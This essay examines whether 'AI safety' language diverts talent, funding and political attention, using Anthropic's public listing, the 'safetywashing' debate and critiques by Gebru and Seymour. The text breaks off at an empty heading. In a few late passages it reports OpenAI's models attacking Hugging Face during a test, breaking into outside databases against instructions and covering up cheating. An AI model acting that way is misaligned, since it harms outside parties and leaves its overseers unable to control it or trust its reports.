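# Does AI safety language redirect talent and funding away from other problems?

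## What is the concern, and what does "AI safety" mean in it?

AI safety is work meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It is a research field and a cause that donors support, and companies building AI also use the phrase to describe themselves to recruits, investors and governments. Critics argue that the phrase attracts researchers, money and political favour that would otherwise have gone to other problems, or that it lets ordinary product development pass for protection of the public. Defenders answer that the dangers are real, and that people who want to reduce them need to work close to the most capable systems.

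Both camps can cite Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. In May 2021, it raised $124 million in an early funding round for the stated purpose of developing AI systems that people could better understand and control, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). In October 2026, the company filed to sell shares to the public. On the cover of the prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it presented its legal form, the public benefit corporation, as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. A public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

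The same company sells AI on an enormous scale. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, and its share sale in November raised $81.3 billion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). It has also committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure (The Tech Portal, 2026, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*).

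Some critics see this as marketing. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the independent research group's chief AI scientist, argued that the company had used a "veneer of safety" to sell itself and was dropping it once it no longer served the company's interest. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a columnist counted 42 uses of the capitalised term "Company Purpose" in a prospectus that also gives investors no assurance that the company will achieve that purpose. The disclaimer is weak evidence by itself, since companies going public routinely hedge their promises. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School made the more substantial point that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous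 AI while conceding that capability could outpace safety.

Defenders of Anthropic can point to what it has given up for safety. It refused to allow the US government unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns (The Indian Express, 2026, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*). On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment, and not to yield to business or political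 pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The dispute with the government is better evidence of the company's commitment than this promise, because the company lost something by it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic, to sound like a normal business, was playing down both the danger of its technology and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, safety language does not appeal to every audience, and a company might stress it to recruits but play it down to shareholders.

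### What the phrase covers

Some of the disagreement comes from the phrase itself. In its narrow sense, AI safety means preventing advanced AI from causing mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Much of this work is called alignment, the attempt to make a system pursue the goals people intend. A broader sense also covers preventing the harms AI systems already cause, such as bias, misinformation, labour exploitation and loss of privacy. Khlaaf had this broader sense in mind when she complained that Anthropic, from its first safety policy onwards, had focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on what current technology does to people. In a third, commercial sense, close to product reliability, a safe model follows the customer's instructions and does not invent facts or delete the wrong files.

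The ambiguity is hard to remove because these meanings overlap. A model that disregards its user's instructions is a defective product today, and the same flaw in a far more powerful system might be catastrophic. A technique that makes models follow instructions more faithfully can therefore legitimately count as safety work in every sense, while also making the product more useful and easier to sell. Anthropic's own list of risks, as Nolan describes it, includes misaligned systems that act independently and at scale, phishing and malware, and the concentration of wealth and power.

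Suppose a laboratory sets up a team to stop its model from ranking women's job applications below men's. One member may see the work as practice for controlling more dangerous systems later. Another may simply think discrimination is wrong. A manager may have picked the project because it is easier than the problems that worry the company's critics and still lets the company report progress on safety. The work is the same whatever the motive and may be worth doing, but only the manager is using the "safety" label to mislead.

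People who misunderstand the term "AI safety" can end up supporting something they didn't intend to. A donor who gives to "AI safety" to help prevent human extinction may end up paying for a more dependable customer-service assistant. A legislator who votes for an "AI safety" bill because of concerns about discriminatory software may get a law about biological weapons. This can happen even if nobody lies to them. Some researchers have proposed calling the narrow sense "existential safety", which would help, but companies would have to give up a phrase whose breadth is useful to them.

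An early Anthropic funding round shows how ambiguous the term "AI safety" can be. In April 2022 the company raised $580 million, with money earmarked for infrastructure to study increasingly powerful models, according to Financial Express. People who believe that dangerous behaviour appears only in powerful models would call those computers safety equipment, but a company needs the same computers to build and sell such models.

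### Four separate claims

Critics often fail to separate four claims that need different evidence. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru made several of them in a 2022 article, and Khlaaf's short remarks on Anthropic contain at least two.

One claim is that capability work, meaning research that makes AI systems better at tasks in general, is labeled as safety work. This could be true even if the label had never led a donor or researcher to change course. Testing the claim would mean checking whether the work improved a system's safety more than its other abilities, which evidence about budgets or careers would not show.

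The remaining claims concern displacement, and assessing them requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a town's food bank collected £10,000 last year and would have collected £12,000 this year, but the school launches an appeal for a new playground and the food bank collects £11,000. The food bank has lost £1,000 because of the appeal, even though its donations rose. Economists call this kind of loss crowding out. The £12,000 is the counterfactual, the amount people would have given the food bank without the appeal, and it can't be observed. If the playground raised £5,000, a fifth of that would otherwise have gone to the food bank, and the rest came from whatever else the townspeople would have done with their money.

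The food bank's donations might also fall because a factory closed, even if the school's appeal had no effect on them. So a rise or fall in a problem's funding doesn't show whether it has been crowded out. An investigator can't observe the £12,000 and has to estimate it, perhaps from a similar town whose school made no appeal. Most of the dispute over AI safety is about estimates like that.

Another form of the concern is that talk of catastrophic risk draws attention and policy away from present harms. Counts of news stories, research grants and legislative hearings can show which subject is growing, but not whether it grew at the other's expense, because they don't show what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can test this more directly by showing warnings of catastrophe to a randomly chosen group of people and comparing that group's concern about bias or misinformation with the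 concern of people who saw no warning. Such experiments only measure effects on opinions, however. A legislature may respond differently because it has a fixed number of sitting days, whereas a survey respondent can worry about two things at once.

A wider charge is that AI safety takes money and people from causes outside AI, such as global health or animal welfare. The charge is strongest where a single donor divides a fixed budget. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, is a major source of AI safety funding and also supports work against poverty and disease, so its grant records are an obvious place to look. Supporting the charge also requires some reason to believe that the donor would otherwise have spent the money on the other cause.

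The charge is much weaker against commercial investment. Most of the people who put $81.3 billion into Anthropic's shares would presumably have bought other shares instead of giving the money to charity. Some of the resulting wealth may even go to other causes. Anthropic has promised at least 5% of its shares to a fund for public benefit, and its seven founders say they will give away 80% of what they own, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). If the donors follow through and the money goes to other causes, a full account would have to weigh these gifts against any earlier loss to such causes.

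Another concern is that safety branding, the presentation of a company as devoted to safety, draws people into building the very systems they worry about. An August episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) said that the people who advance AI mix with the people who try to make it safe. To show how odd this is, it compared them to oil companies and environmental campaigners who all belonged to one "fossil fuel community", went to the same parties, and thought nothing of it if Greta Thunberg tired of protest and became a coal baron.

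A comparison alone cannot test the recruitment claim. Researchers would need to know what recruits do once they arrive, what they would have done instead, whether the company's reputation for safety influenced them more than the salary did, and who else would have taken the job. If a laboratory could have hired an equally able engineer the next week, the recruit has not sped up AI much, but the field they left still has one fewer worker.

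Some of these claims could be true and others false, and the people who make them often disagree with each other. Someone who fears extinction may accuse a laboratory of mislabelling its research and luring away idealistic engineers, yet still think that catastrophic risk deserves more attention than it gets. Someone in Khlaaf's position objects to prioritising catastrophic risk at all. A finding that supports one critic's argument may not support the other's.

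### Intention and effect

Diversion may be deliberate or unintentional. A company could advertise its concern for safety to attract engineers it plans to assign to products. It could also advertise that concern in good faith, then assign the engineers to products under pressure from customers. Other fields would lose the same people in either case. Researchers could see this effect in hiring records, but they would need internal documents or testimony to determine the company's motive.

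Self-persuasion is common and falls somewhere between fraud and good faith. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, described to the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, a Silicon Valley "bubble" whose members really think their work is for the good of humanity. They aren't lying, but their employer's interests may still shape which arguments they find convincing. Kreps also said that the real test of a public-benefit commitment comes when the benefit grows costly, a test that can be applied without knowing what a founder privately believes.

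### The word "safetywashing"

The mislabelling charge is usually called "ethics washing", meaning lip service to ethics without a change in conduct. Critics adapted the term from "greenwashing" when technology companies began to publish ethical principles for AI. Jay Westerveld had coined "greenwashing" for hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment while saving on laundry.

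*Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post published on 1 July 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a staple subject, brought the term "safetywashing" into wide use among people worried about catastrophic risk. Adam Scholl compared the practice to greenwashing, using the example of the oil company Chevron, which spends little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California but many millions on advertisements about it. He argued that as the field of alignment attracted more resources, more people would have reason to portray their projects as friendlier to alignment than they were. His example was a new company that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl admitted that he knew the company only from its website. He also allowed that greenwashing often does some real good, and that some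 environmental signs in hotels are surely the work of people who care.

Scholl may not have been the first to use the word "safetywashing". A reader commented on *Safetywashing* that people in AI ethics had used the word often in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps in private chat groups. Scholl had searched for earlier uses before writing and found little.

A second post, *Beware safety-washing*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong on 13 January 2023. Its author had drafted it before noticing Scholl's. It defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that a company makes safety a high priority. The methods it lists include choosing whichever approach to safety is most convenient for the company, and starting a safety team that is shown to journalists but given little power. One harm it lists is that people will work for dangerous projects,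 or fund them, because they do not know what those projects do. This connects the mislabelling claim to the recruitment claim, since a false label matters more if people choose their careers by it.

By July 2024 the word had reached the research literature. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of safety tests, uses it for gains in capability that researchers present as gains in safety. Scholl was describing misleading conduct, but the newer sense can apply to a research result even if everyone involved was sincere.

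The analogy with greenwashing is weaker for both senses of "safetywashing" because outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions but have no comparable way to measure how much a laboratory has done to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened. Researchers also disagree about which approaches would help. People can therefore easily use "safetywashing" to describe any safety work they think is misguided.

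## How does the argument that safety language diverts effort run?

Scholl worried about individual projects with misleading labels. Timnit Gebru has claimed more broadly that the pursuit of AI safety has steered the whole field of AI towards the wrong problems.

Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she refused a demand to take her name off a paper about large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. She says that Google fired her, while Google says that she resigned. According to TIME, she and her co-authors had argued that the biases in these models came from a decision to put speed before safety. So she was defending safety, in the broad sense, two years before she attacked a "brand" of it. She founded and now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

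### Donors, laboratories and larger models

Gebru (2022) published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* in Wired that November, while reporters were examining effective altruism's ties to Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur whose business had just collapsed. She thought they were overlooking the movement's influence on AI research, where she said it was creating a race to spread harmful systems.

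Gebru argues that many effective altruists see preventing an AI apocalypse as the best use of money and effort. The movement began with global poverty, but its careers service now puts technical AI safety research and AI governance at the top of its list, according to a guide by Globaia to the ideas Gebru criticises. In her account, billionaires who share this priority give to organisations that do too. Some of those organisations believe the best protection is to build a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at almost any intellectual task, before someone else builds a dangerous one. Researchers follow the grants and salaries, and other uses of the technology go without money. OpenAI, Gebru's main example, trains larger and larger language models, as do its competitors. The models repeat the prejudices in the text they learned from and produce misinformation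 in bulk, which hurts marginalised groups most.

Gebru's counter-example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that develops technology for te reo Māori, the Māori language. The people doing the work belong to the community it is for, and its purpose is definite enough that they don't need a machine that can do everything. Gebru sees projects like this as examples of what AI research could look like if different people controlled the funding.

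### Why aim for general intelligence at all?

The Wired article explains research priorities by the money behind them, but not why rich donors and engineers find AGI so attractive. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed an answer in a 2024 paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human lives and abilities. The rationalists are a largely online community devoted to better reasoning, where much of the early worry about AI developed. Longtermists think that decisions now should give heavy weight to the interests of people who may live in the far future.

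Gebru and Torres trace the goal of building AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They argue that that tradition's racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among the people pursuing AGI, and that talk of "safety" and benefiting humanity helps those people evade accountability. They do not claim that everyone who works on AGI holds these beliefs.

The argument from ancestry is the weakest part of the case. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both eugenicists, developed the statistics of correlation, which researchers who study bias in software use every day. An idea's origin can't show whether an estimate of risk is wrong or whether a grant hurt anybody. It might help explain whose suffering a movement overlooks, but showing this would take evidence about what the movement does now.

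A better argument in the paper is about testing. An engineer can check a speech recogniser for te reo Māori by counting the words it mishears, and repeat the count for older speakers or regional accents. Nobody can test a system with unlimited uses this way, because nobody can list all the conditions it has to meet. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. Laboratories can reply that they test general models on many separate tasks, but those tests cover only the uses they have thought of. Many people who fear extinction also worry about untestable systems, so some of the paper's opponents have reason to support it on this point.

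### Seymour's version

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance at more than 10% in the next decade. In the Jacobin article *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour called such warnings "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. On this view, people who say a product could end humanity are also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful.

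Seymour then asks why anyone would keep building something they thought had a 10% chance of killing everyone. His answer is that developers use the risk itself to justify continuing, and even hurrying, because they believe that if the conscientious ones stop, unscrupulous ones will carry on.

Seymour thinks that fear of a future superintelligence misdirects both opposition and regulation. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of his article, lists the problems he thinks this fear obscures. Employers can use the prospect of automation to hold down wages before any machine can do the work. Data centres consume water, energy and materials. Criminals can exploit poorly protected systems for fraud and blackmail. Gebru stressed the role of donors and the loss of research funding, whereas in Seymour's account the money comes mainly from investors and the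 main loss is political attention.

Other writers made similar complaints that month. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argued that AI's damage is already visible. The article also links exaggerated claims about AI's abilities to its premature use in war and health care, so hype may add to present harms as well as distract from them. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball complained that journalists treat people in the industry as the experts and ignore outside critics or confine them to a "sceptics box". Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* puts some of the blame on the critics' own side, arguing that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI. If that is right, the industry's framing got some of its attention because few people on the left offered another.

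Some evidence already counts against Seymour's claim about regulation. A Los Angeles Times columnist agreed with him in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that extinction warnings distract from job losses and environmental damage, but also reported that politicians had "fallen over each other" to propose laws restraining AI research. Those laws might do little about wages or water, but an industry that wanted to avoid regulation would hardly welcome them. The idea that concern about one kind of harm reduces concern about another, which philosophers have formalised as the Distraction Argument, needs to be tested by experiment.

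### Did safety money start the race?

Fear of AI helped to create at least two of the leading laboratories. Seymour notes that such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 to compete with DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had recently bought. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they thought it focused too much on ordinary commercial products, according to Slow Boring's *It’s not “bad marketing” from A.I. companies*, by the journalist Matthew Yglesias. OpenAI and Anthropic might not exist without people who took catastrophic risk seriously, which strongly supports Gebru's argument.

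But OpenAI's founders were trying to catch up with a laboratory that Google already funded. Google's researchers published the transformer, the basic design of today's language models, in 2017, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI two years later. The heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have mostly dismissed or played down the danger of extinction, yet their companies have spent heavily on AI. Even *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page introducing the paper, opens with big technology companies "throwing money" at AGI, and gives Sam Altman's price for it as seven trillion dollars, more than any philanthropist could pay. Safety concerns probably brought new competitors into a race that commercial interest would have started anyway, perhaps some years later.

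A few years could still matter a great deal, and early funding can have a disproportionate effect. Anthropic's share sale raised about 650 times as much as its $124 million round in 2021, but without that round there might have been no company. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to know when equally capable models would have appeared without OpenAI and Anthropic, and there is no comparable AI industry without them to study.

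### Do shared donors show shared aims?

Much of the TESCREAL argument rests on connections between people. Torres gave the example of Nick Bostrom in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation between the paper's two authors. Bostrom is the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the fear of runaway AI. He has close ties to rationalism and effective altruism and helped to found longtermism, and his institute at Oxford shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Tracing every link person by person became unmanageable, so the two authors invented the acronym.

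Shared offices are good evidence that ideas travelled between these groups, but people can share an office and a donor while wanting opposite things. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has invested in DeepMind and Anthropic and has also donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Two of the institute's leaders published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A grant to the institute did not directly pay for a larger language model, whereas an investment in Anthropic did. Anyone who counts both as "AI safety money" will overstate how much of it went into the AI race.

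The disagreements go deeper among people who welcome AGI. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly dismissed attempts to protect humanity from replacement by AI as "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, has said that people should not resist being succeeded by machines. Effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, mock those who fear it as "doomers". Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. One test is whether knowing that a donor belongs to the bundle helps predict whether the donor will support a ban on training larger models. These disagreements suggest that it helps very little.

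Torres replies in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the boosters and the doomers have common origins and can be understood only together. This reply has some force, because both sides believe that superintelligence may arrive soon and that little else is as important. That belief could draw attention away from biased hiring software whether the person holding it is hopeful or terrified. But it doesn't follow from these common origins that people who fear AGI want somebody to build it faster.

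### What would the money have paid for instead?

Gebru concludes that large models do more harm and alternatives get less support. The harm depends on how much people use a model as well as on its size. Suppose a new model gives prejudiced answers half as often as the old one, but people use it ten times as much. The number of prejudiced answers then rises fivefold. A laboratory's claim of progress on bias and Gebru's claim that more people are suffering from it could both be true. To attribute the increase to safety money, though, Gebru would also have to show that safety donors were responsible for the extra use.

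The claim about alternatives is harder to support. Te Hiku Media shows that people can build useful AI for a defined purpose and a particular community, but not that such projects lost money to AI safety. A donor whose main fear is extinction would probably not otherwise have paid for Māori speech technology. Malaria prevention is more likely to have lost funding, because effective altruism began with causes like it.

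Language projects could still lose out in other ways. A public research agency with a fixed AI budget might favour whatever subject is fashionable. A large company might announce that its general model handles te reo Māori. Funders might then see no need for a specialist model, even if it worked better. Both losses are plausible, but the second would result from the commercial success of large models, with or without safety branding.

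These doubts don't undermine Gebru's point that research could take another direction. Newport observes in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that systems for studying proteins and driving cars have very little to do with large language models. Slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore not stop progress in AI generally, and defenders of the race cannot claim every benefit of AI as a benefit of building larger language models.

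### If the catastrophic risk is real

Seymour argues that a language model, like a thermostat, has no goals of its own. In his view, researchers who speak of a model's goals are describing regularities in its behaviour, and are mistaken to treat these regularities as inner causes that could produce new goals, such as self-preservation. He interprets the recent attack on Hugging Face, an AI company, in the same way. OpenAI's models carried out the attack during a test, but OpenAI had given them tools and relaxed their restrictions, so he thinks they did what their developers had set them up to do.

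That rightly puts the responsibility on OpenAI, but it does little to remove the danger. A model's behaviour can harm people even if no real intention lies behind it, just as a faulty thermostat can burn down a house. Seymour himself accepts that describing models as if they had goals predicts their behaviour well in a range of tested circumstances.

Other experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. The Los Angeles Times columnist quoted Michael Vermeer of the Rand Corporation, a research institute, who thinks predictions of extinction are better understood as "prophecies" because they all depend on assumptions nobody can test. He and his colleagues studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They found that each threat would require human action and that anyone trying to cause extinction would face significant constraints, though they could not rule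 it out. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and become safe, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. A change of mind by someone with his record deserves some weight, although it is still a forecast. He announced at the same time that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, which Gebru might regard as an example of the diversion she describes.

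If Christiano is right, Seymour's argument is much weaker, because it depends on the threats being unfounded. A real threat would deserve both opposition and regulation. Gebru's account of the race is much less affected, because if advanced AI could kill everyone, donors who helped to speed it up made a worse mistake than the one she accuses them of. Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (Jacobin, 2026) treats the existential risks as real and also calls for taking on the industry's concentrated power. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* objects to private companies holding such power whether or not extinction follows.

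Gebru would have to drop any suggestion that all spending on catastrophic risk is a diversion, because work that really made extinction less likely would protect marginalised people along with everyone else. She would then have to argue that the particular work she criticises doesn't reduce the risk, or that it takes too much talent and funding from other problems.

### Sincere people and different priorities

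Defenders often reply that the fears are sincere. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "demonstrably false" that talk of extinction is a corporate publicity stunt, since the concerns go back decades (openparliament.ca). He granted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thought most were frightened of what they were building and wanted someone to step in and defuse the race. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, supports him on the history. He spent months among people with these fears more than a decade ago, when AI was barely present in everyday life, and his account is useful because they never convinced him. Yglesias adds that predicting extinction and mass unemployment is such bad messaging that it probably isn't intended as messaging.

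These replies defeat the accusation that companies invented the danger to sell products, but not the diversion argument, which doesn't depend on anyone lying. Seymour says he doesn't doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger. For example, a donor who fears extinction might back a new laboratory whose founder sincerely believes that only people with the most powerful models can learn to control them. An engineer might leave a job in medical software to help. If the laboratory then sells a chatbot to pay for its computers and a rival speeds up its own plans, the race is faster and medical software has lost an engineer, even though everyone was honest.

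Whether that outcome is bad depends on what the laboratory achieves and on how much the danger matters compared with other problems. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a one in 100,000 chance amounts to 80,000. Work on catastrophic risk could justify large losses elsewhere at the higher figure, provided that it lowered the risk by a worthwhile amount, but at the lower figure many familiar problems have a better claim to talent and funding. Effective altruists also ask how neglected a problem is, because an extra grant usually achieves more where few others are giving. Gebru gives more weight to injustice that is certainly happening and to who gets to decide which problems count, and better evidence about the race would not settle that disagreement.

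The two camps quarrel, but they have some concerns in common. The effective altruist post *How to engage with AI 4 social justice actors* says that researchers like Gebru should be natural allies of the movement. It argues that she and Margaret Mitchell, who both lost their jobs on Google's ethical AI team, deserve as much support as possible, because their treatment shows the danger of leaving a powerful technology to a few unaccountable firms. Independent inspections of those firms could serve both causes. But a foundation with only one grant to give would still have to choose between research on loss of control over AI and work on discriminatory software.

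## Why would an organisation overstate its safety work?

A foundation that has decided to fund research on loss of control over AI must still choose whose research to pay for, and it usually knows less about that research than the applicants do. Customers, recruits, investors and legislators are in a similar position with an AI laboratory. Any of them may reward safety, but few can check how much of it they are getting, so an organisation can gain by overstating its safety work.

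In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) identified three incentives for companies to research safe AI development: reputation, regulation and usefulness to the product. They wanted to identify the research that companies would neglect without outside money, and did not accuse anyone of exaggerating. But an incentive to do safety work can become an incentive to overstate it if appearing safe earns the same reward.

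### Customers, recruits and investors

Delaney and colleagues argue that a good reputation for safety will probably bring a company more customers and better staff. Safety work may also spare it the embarrassment of a large accident, but only if the work is real, because publicity doesn't stop a model from helping a criminal. Overstated claims can still impress customers, who can't check all of them. A bank choosing between two models can count how often each invents a fact, but it can't test how carefully either company will handle a much more powerful successor. Gioino (2026) reports in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that Amodei has told Fortune that Anthropic's emphasis on safety assures corporate buyers its models are less risky than its competitors'.

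In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues describe how a company can use safety tests for public relations. It reports scores that may all be accurate but tend to rise as models become more capable, and presents the rise as evidence of responsible development. They think companies do this most under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny.

A reputation for safety can also bring authority over what counts as safe. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 safety documents from three large chatbot companies. They found that the companies spread responsibility among themselves, users and governments without making clear who would answer for a failure. The companies described the risks as broad and urgent, and offered their own monitoring and testing in response. De and colleagues conclude that this language makes the companies look like good stewards while limiting outside oversight.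 Close reading can reveal this slant, but not whether anyone intended it or whether it persuaded any regulator.

Recruiting gives a company another reason to exaggerate its safety work. An engineer who fears advanced AI may choose the laboratory she thinks is more careful, even if it pays less. A company that convinces people like her that its product work serves safety has more applicants to choose from and may save on salaries. She will learn little about whose objections influence decisions there until she has joined, and by then leaving could mean giving up valuable shares. But staff are also best placed to expose an exaggeration, and those who joined because of safety are likely to object, perhaps publicly, if the claim turns out to be false.

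Investors may want safety because it lowers the chance that a lawsuit, a ban or an accident will destroy their investment. They may also take talk of extraordinary safeguards as a sign that the product is extremely powerful, as Seymour argued. An investor worried about lawsuits wants to hear that the danger is under control, while one hoping for a world-changing product may be pleased to hear that the danger is enormous. If Mowshowitz was right that Anthropic's prospectus played down the danger, the company was thinking more of the investor worried about lawsuits by the time it sold shares to the public.

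### Regulators, grant-makers and colleagues

Companies may do safety research to comply with regulation. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues noted that many jurisdictions were considering rules to make AI decisions explainable in important contexts, and that the methods needed for this might also help to prevent accidents. A company can benefit from overstating its work if the regulator inspects the paperwork but not the model. For example, a lender could attach a plausible explanation to every refused loan, even if the explanation had nothing to do with how the software reached the decision. A company may also hope that voluntary safety work will persuade legislators that they don't need a law, and the work only has to look sufficient to do that.

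Other safety research pays for itself by improving the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, so a company with no interest in safety would still pay for it. A company can be tempted to count the whole cost as safety spending. Delaney and colleagues say there is no clear boundary between safety research and capability research, which makes such a claim hard to disprove.

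Safety work with less commercial value can suffer. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little incentive to study dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, or to build small models that deceive people so that researchers can test whether safety methods catch them. They expected the same of designing systems to be safe from the start, for example with formal proofs of how they will behave. A company could therefore spend heavily on real safety work and still neglect the parts that don't help it sell products.

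Researchers who apply for grants also have reasons to stretch the safety label. Suppose a doctoral student has found a way to make models better at long calculations. A safety fund has more money than the general science agency, so she adds to her application that people can check a model more easily if it shows its steps. That may well be true, but Ren and colleagues warn that such framing can produce a great deal of research that is presented as safety work but improves safety no more than general ability. If the student wins the grant, the immediate loser is probably another safety project that applied to the same fund, not malaria prevention or work on biased software.

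Research can also gain the safety label without anyone asking for money. In what Ren and colleagues call "safety by association", people tend to treat research by a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research by default, even when it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from looking like ordinary capability research. A laboratory that moved an engineer from its product team to its safety team might then appear to publish more safety research, even if her work had not changed. Ren and colleagues offer this explanation, like those about public relations and grants, in discussing their results, but they did not measure how often any of the three occurs.

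### When does a safety claim tell outsiders anything?

Suppose one laboratory is sincerely committed to safety and another cares only about money. Publishing a safety statement costs either of them $100,000 in staff time, and if the public believes the statement, the extra customers and recruits are worth $50 million. (These figures are invented.) Both laboratories therefore publish. A reader who thought a laboratory had an even chance of being sincere should still think so after reading its statement, because the insincere one would have written the same thing.

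Now suppose that either laboratory could delay a model for three months of extra testing. The delay would lose it $60 million in sales and earn it trust worth $50 million. The insincere laboratory would end up $10 million worse off, so it releases the model on time. The sincere laboratory also cares about preventing harm, and would pay $30 million for the extra testing even if nobody noticed. The delay is worth $80 million to it, so it waits. Outsiders can now tell the two apart. The delay is a costly signal, an act that shows commitment because it would be too expensive for an organisation without that commitment.

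The result depends on the numbers. If the delay earned $70 million in trust, the insincere laboratory would profit by waiting, so both laboratories would wait. Both would also wait if the delay cost only $5 million, perhaps because the model wasn't ready to sell. If it cost $100 million, even the sincere laboratory would release on time, so a failure to delay doesn't prove that a company is insincere.

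The general condition is T < C < T + V, where C is the cost of the delay, T is the value of the trust it earns, and V is what the sincere laboratory would pay for the extra safety. Outsiders can sometimes estimate C from a company's sales. T is harder to estimate, and V is what they are trying to find out. A company's actual delays and pauses are therefore better evidence than its statements, but outsiders still need to check what the company gave up and what it gained each time.

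### Warnings as marketing

The charge that companies use fear to sell AI amounts to a claim that T is large. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times. In 2019, OpenAI said that its GPT-2 model was too dangerous for general release. It later released the model, and in Olson's view the only result was greater curiosity about what OpenAI was building. OpenAI had no chatbot business at the time, so it probably lost little by delaying the release, and a sincere company might have done the same as one seeking publicity.

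Olson saw the same pattern when Anthropic announced, with a slick video, that its Mythos model was too dangerous to distribute widely and limited it to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon. She suspected that Anthropic was preparing the ground for its share sale. She also suggested why warnings might work as advertising. Research going back to the 1940s has found that admitting an argument's weaknesses can make it more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people. A chief executive who volunteers that his product is dangerous may therefore seem more trustworthy about everything else.

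But Olson admitted that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, and that without access to the model it was hard to tell how far Anthropic was exaggerating. Her column appeared before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose authors are sceptical of predictions of doom, recounts that the models broke into outside databases against instructions and covered up cheating. Even if they helped sales, warnings that AI could be used for hacking now look much better founded than the warning about GPT-2.

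### Warnings as regulatory capture

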